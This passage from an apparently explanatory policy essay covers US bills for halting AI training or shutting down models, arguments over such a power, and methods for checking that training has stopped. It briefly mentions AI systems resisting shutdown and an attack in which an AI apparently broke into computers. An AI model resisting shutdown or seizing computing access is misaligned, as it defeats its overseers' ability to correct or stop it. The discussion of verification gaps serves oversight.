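Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes before then. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Senate blocked a related proposal, Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, in September. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said in September that action on AI was a high priority.

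### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much broader law in September 2026. Their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

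This bill would fill the largest gap in the AI Kill Switch Act because it targets development itself, before any incident occurs. A developer could break the law by training a model that was never released and never harmed anyone, so the list of forbidden traits would matter a great deal. As the article's title suggests, critics think it would cover systems that people already use. In November Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

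### Arguments for and against a halt power

Supporters of a clear power can point out that in June, officials who thought a model was dangerous had to use an export law, so they cut off foreigners even though their concern was what the model could do. Anthropic objected to the order but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A good statute could give developers an appeal and a deadline, neither of which the June letter seems to have offered. It would also save time in an emergency by avoiding a dispute over the meaning of "allocate".

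Bill Gates thinks the debate is premature. He told NBC News that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down, and that he would prefer mandatory monitoring. The Hugging Face attack weakens the first half of his claim, but breaking into a computer is not the same as resisting shutdown. Monitoring would also make a halt power more useful, since officials cannot sensibly halt a run they don't know about.

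A more serious worry is that a President could use a halt power to punish a developer he disliked or to help its rivals. The Defense Department had excluded Anthropic from military contracts before the June order, and Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling the company out. Allies of the administration denied it, but Trump's later boast about stopping Amodei made their denial less credible. The AI Kill Switch Act would reduce the risk of abuse by requiring a specific incident and a report to Congress, but one official would both decide whether an incident had happened and hear the first appeal.

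Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. Outsiders could not judge the June order because they had not seen it. Officials sometimes have good reason to withhold details, since publishing a jailbreak would help people use it. They could still publish the order's legal basis and scope, and show the technical evidence to a judge in private.

Officials who act quickly are likely to make mistakes. The congressional report that Frankfurter quoted called L-208 "an administrative error, based upon a statistical misconception", and the board kept the gold mines closed long after it was clear that few miners had moved to copper. A mistaken halt to training would usually do less damage than a mistaken shutdown of a finished model, because the developer can save a checkpoint and resume later, while a shutdown could immediately interrupt hospitals and banks. This is a good reason to give officials a short-term,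 renewable power over training runs and to set a higher standard for shutting down a public service.

Foreign rivals might gain from an American halt. Trump says only China is happy about the campaign against AI. Chinese companies own far less AI compute than American ones, so a halt of a few weeks would be unlikely to end the American lead, though a halt of a year could. Altman accepts the drawbacks of slowing down but wants the government's help with international coordination. Vice President JD Vance is suspicious of companies that ask for regulation and told reporters that such requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to the Associated Press' *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (2026). Leading developers might benefit if a law kept their competitors from catching up.

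### Checking that training has stopped

An inspector could easily see whether a gold mine had closed, and L-208 also required owners to keep records for two years and open them to inspection. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a model or answering questions.

An order to shut down a whole cluster would be fairly simple to check, because the electricity meter would show a large drop in demand and inspectors could see that the machines were idle. But the shutdown would also stop any useful inference on the same chips.

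If the order covers only training, inspectors could enforce it by making the owner disconnect the links between groups of, say, 64 GPUs. Each group could still answer users' questions, because a few dozen GPUs can run a copy of a finished model on their own. But the groups could not easily train one large model together, because that requires constant communication across the whole cluster. The owner would still need a slower connection to the outside world to serve users, so inspectors would have to monitor how much data passed through it.

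Officials could also record a digital fingerprint of the latest checkpoint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. When the halt ended, they could confirm that the developer was resuming from the same file. The fingerprint would not show whether someone had copied the checkpoint and continued training elsewhere. To look for such a copy, officials would need records from every cloud company the developer uses, and cooperation from other governments if the copy was abroad. Small experiments on a few hundred chips would be very hard to find.

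The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to verify compliance through audits, data from the company's systems, on-site inspections or other forensic work. It gives that job to CISA, which, according to the Brennan Center, has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration. A developer's engineers would understand its cluster far better than the inspectors would. CISA would need to hire people who have run large training jobs, and most of them work for the companies it would be inspecting.
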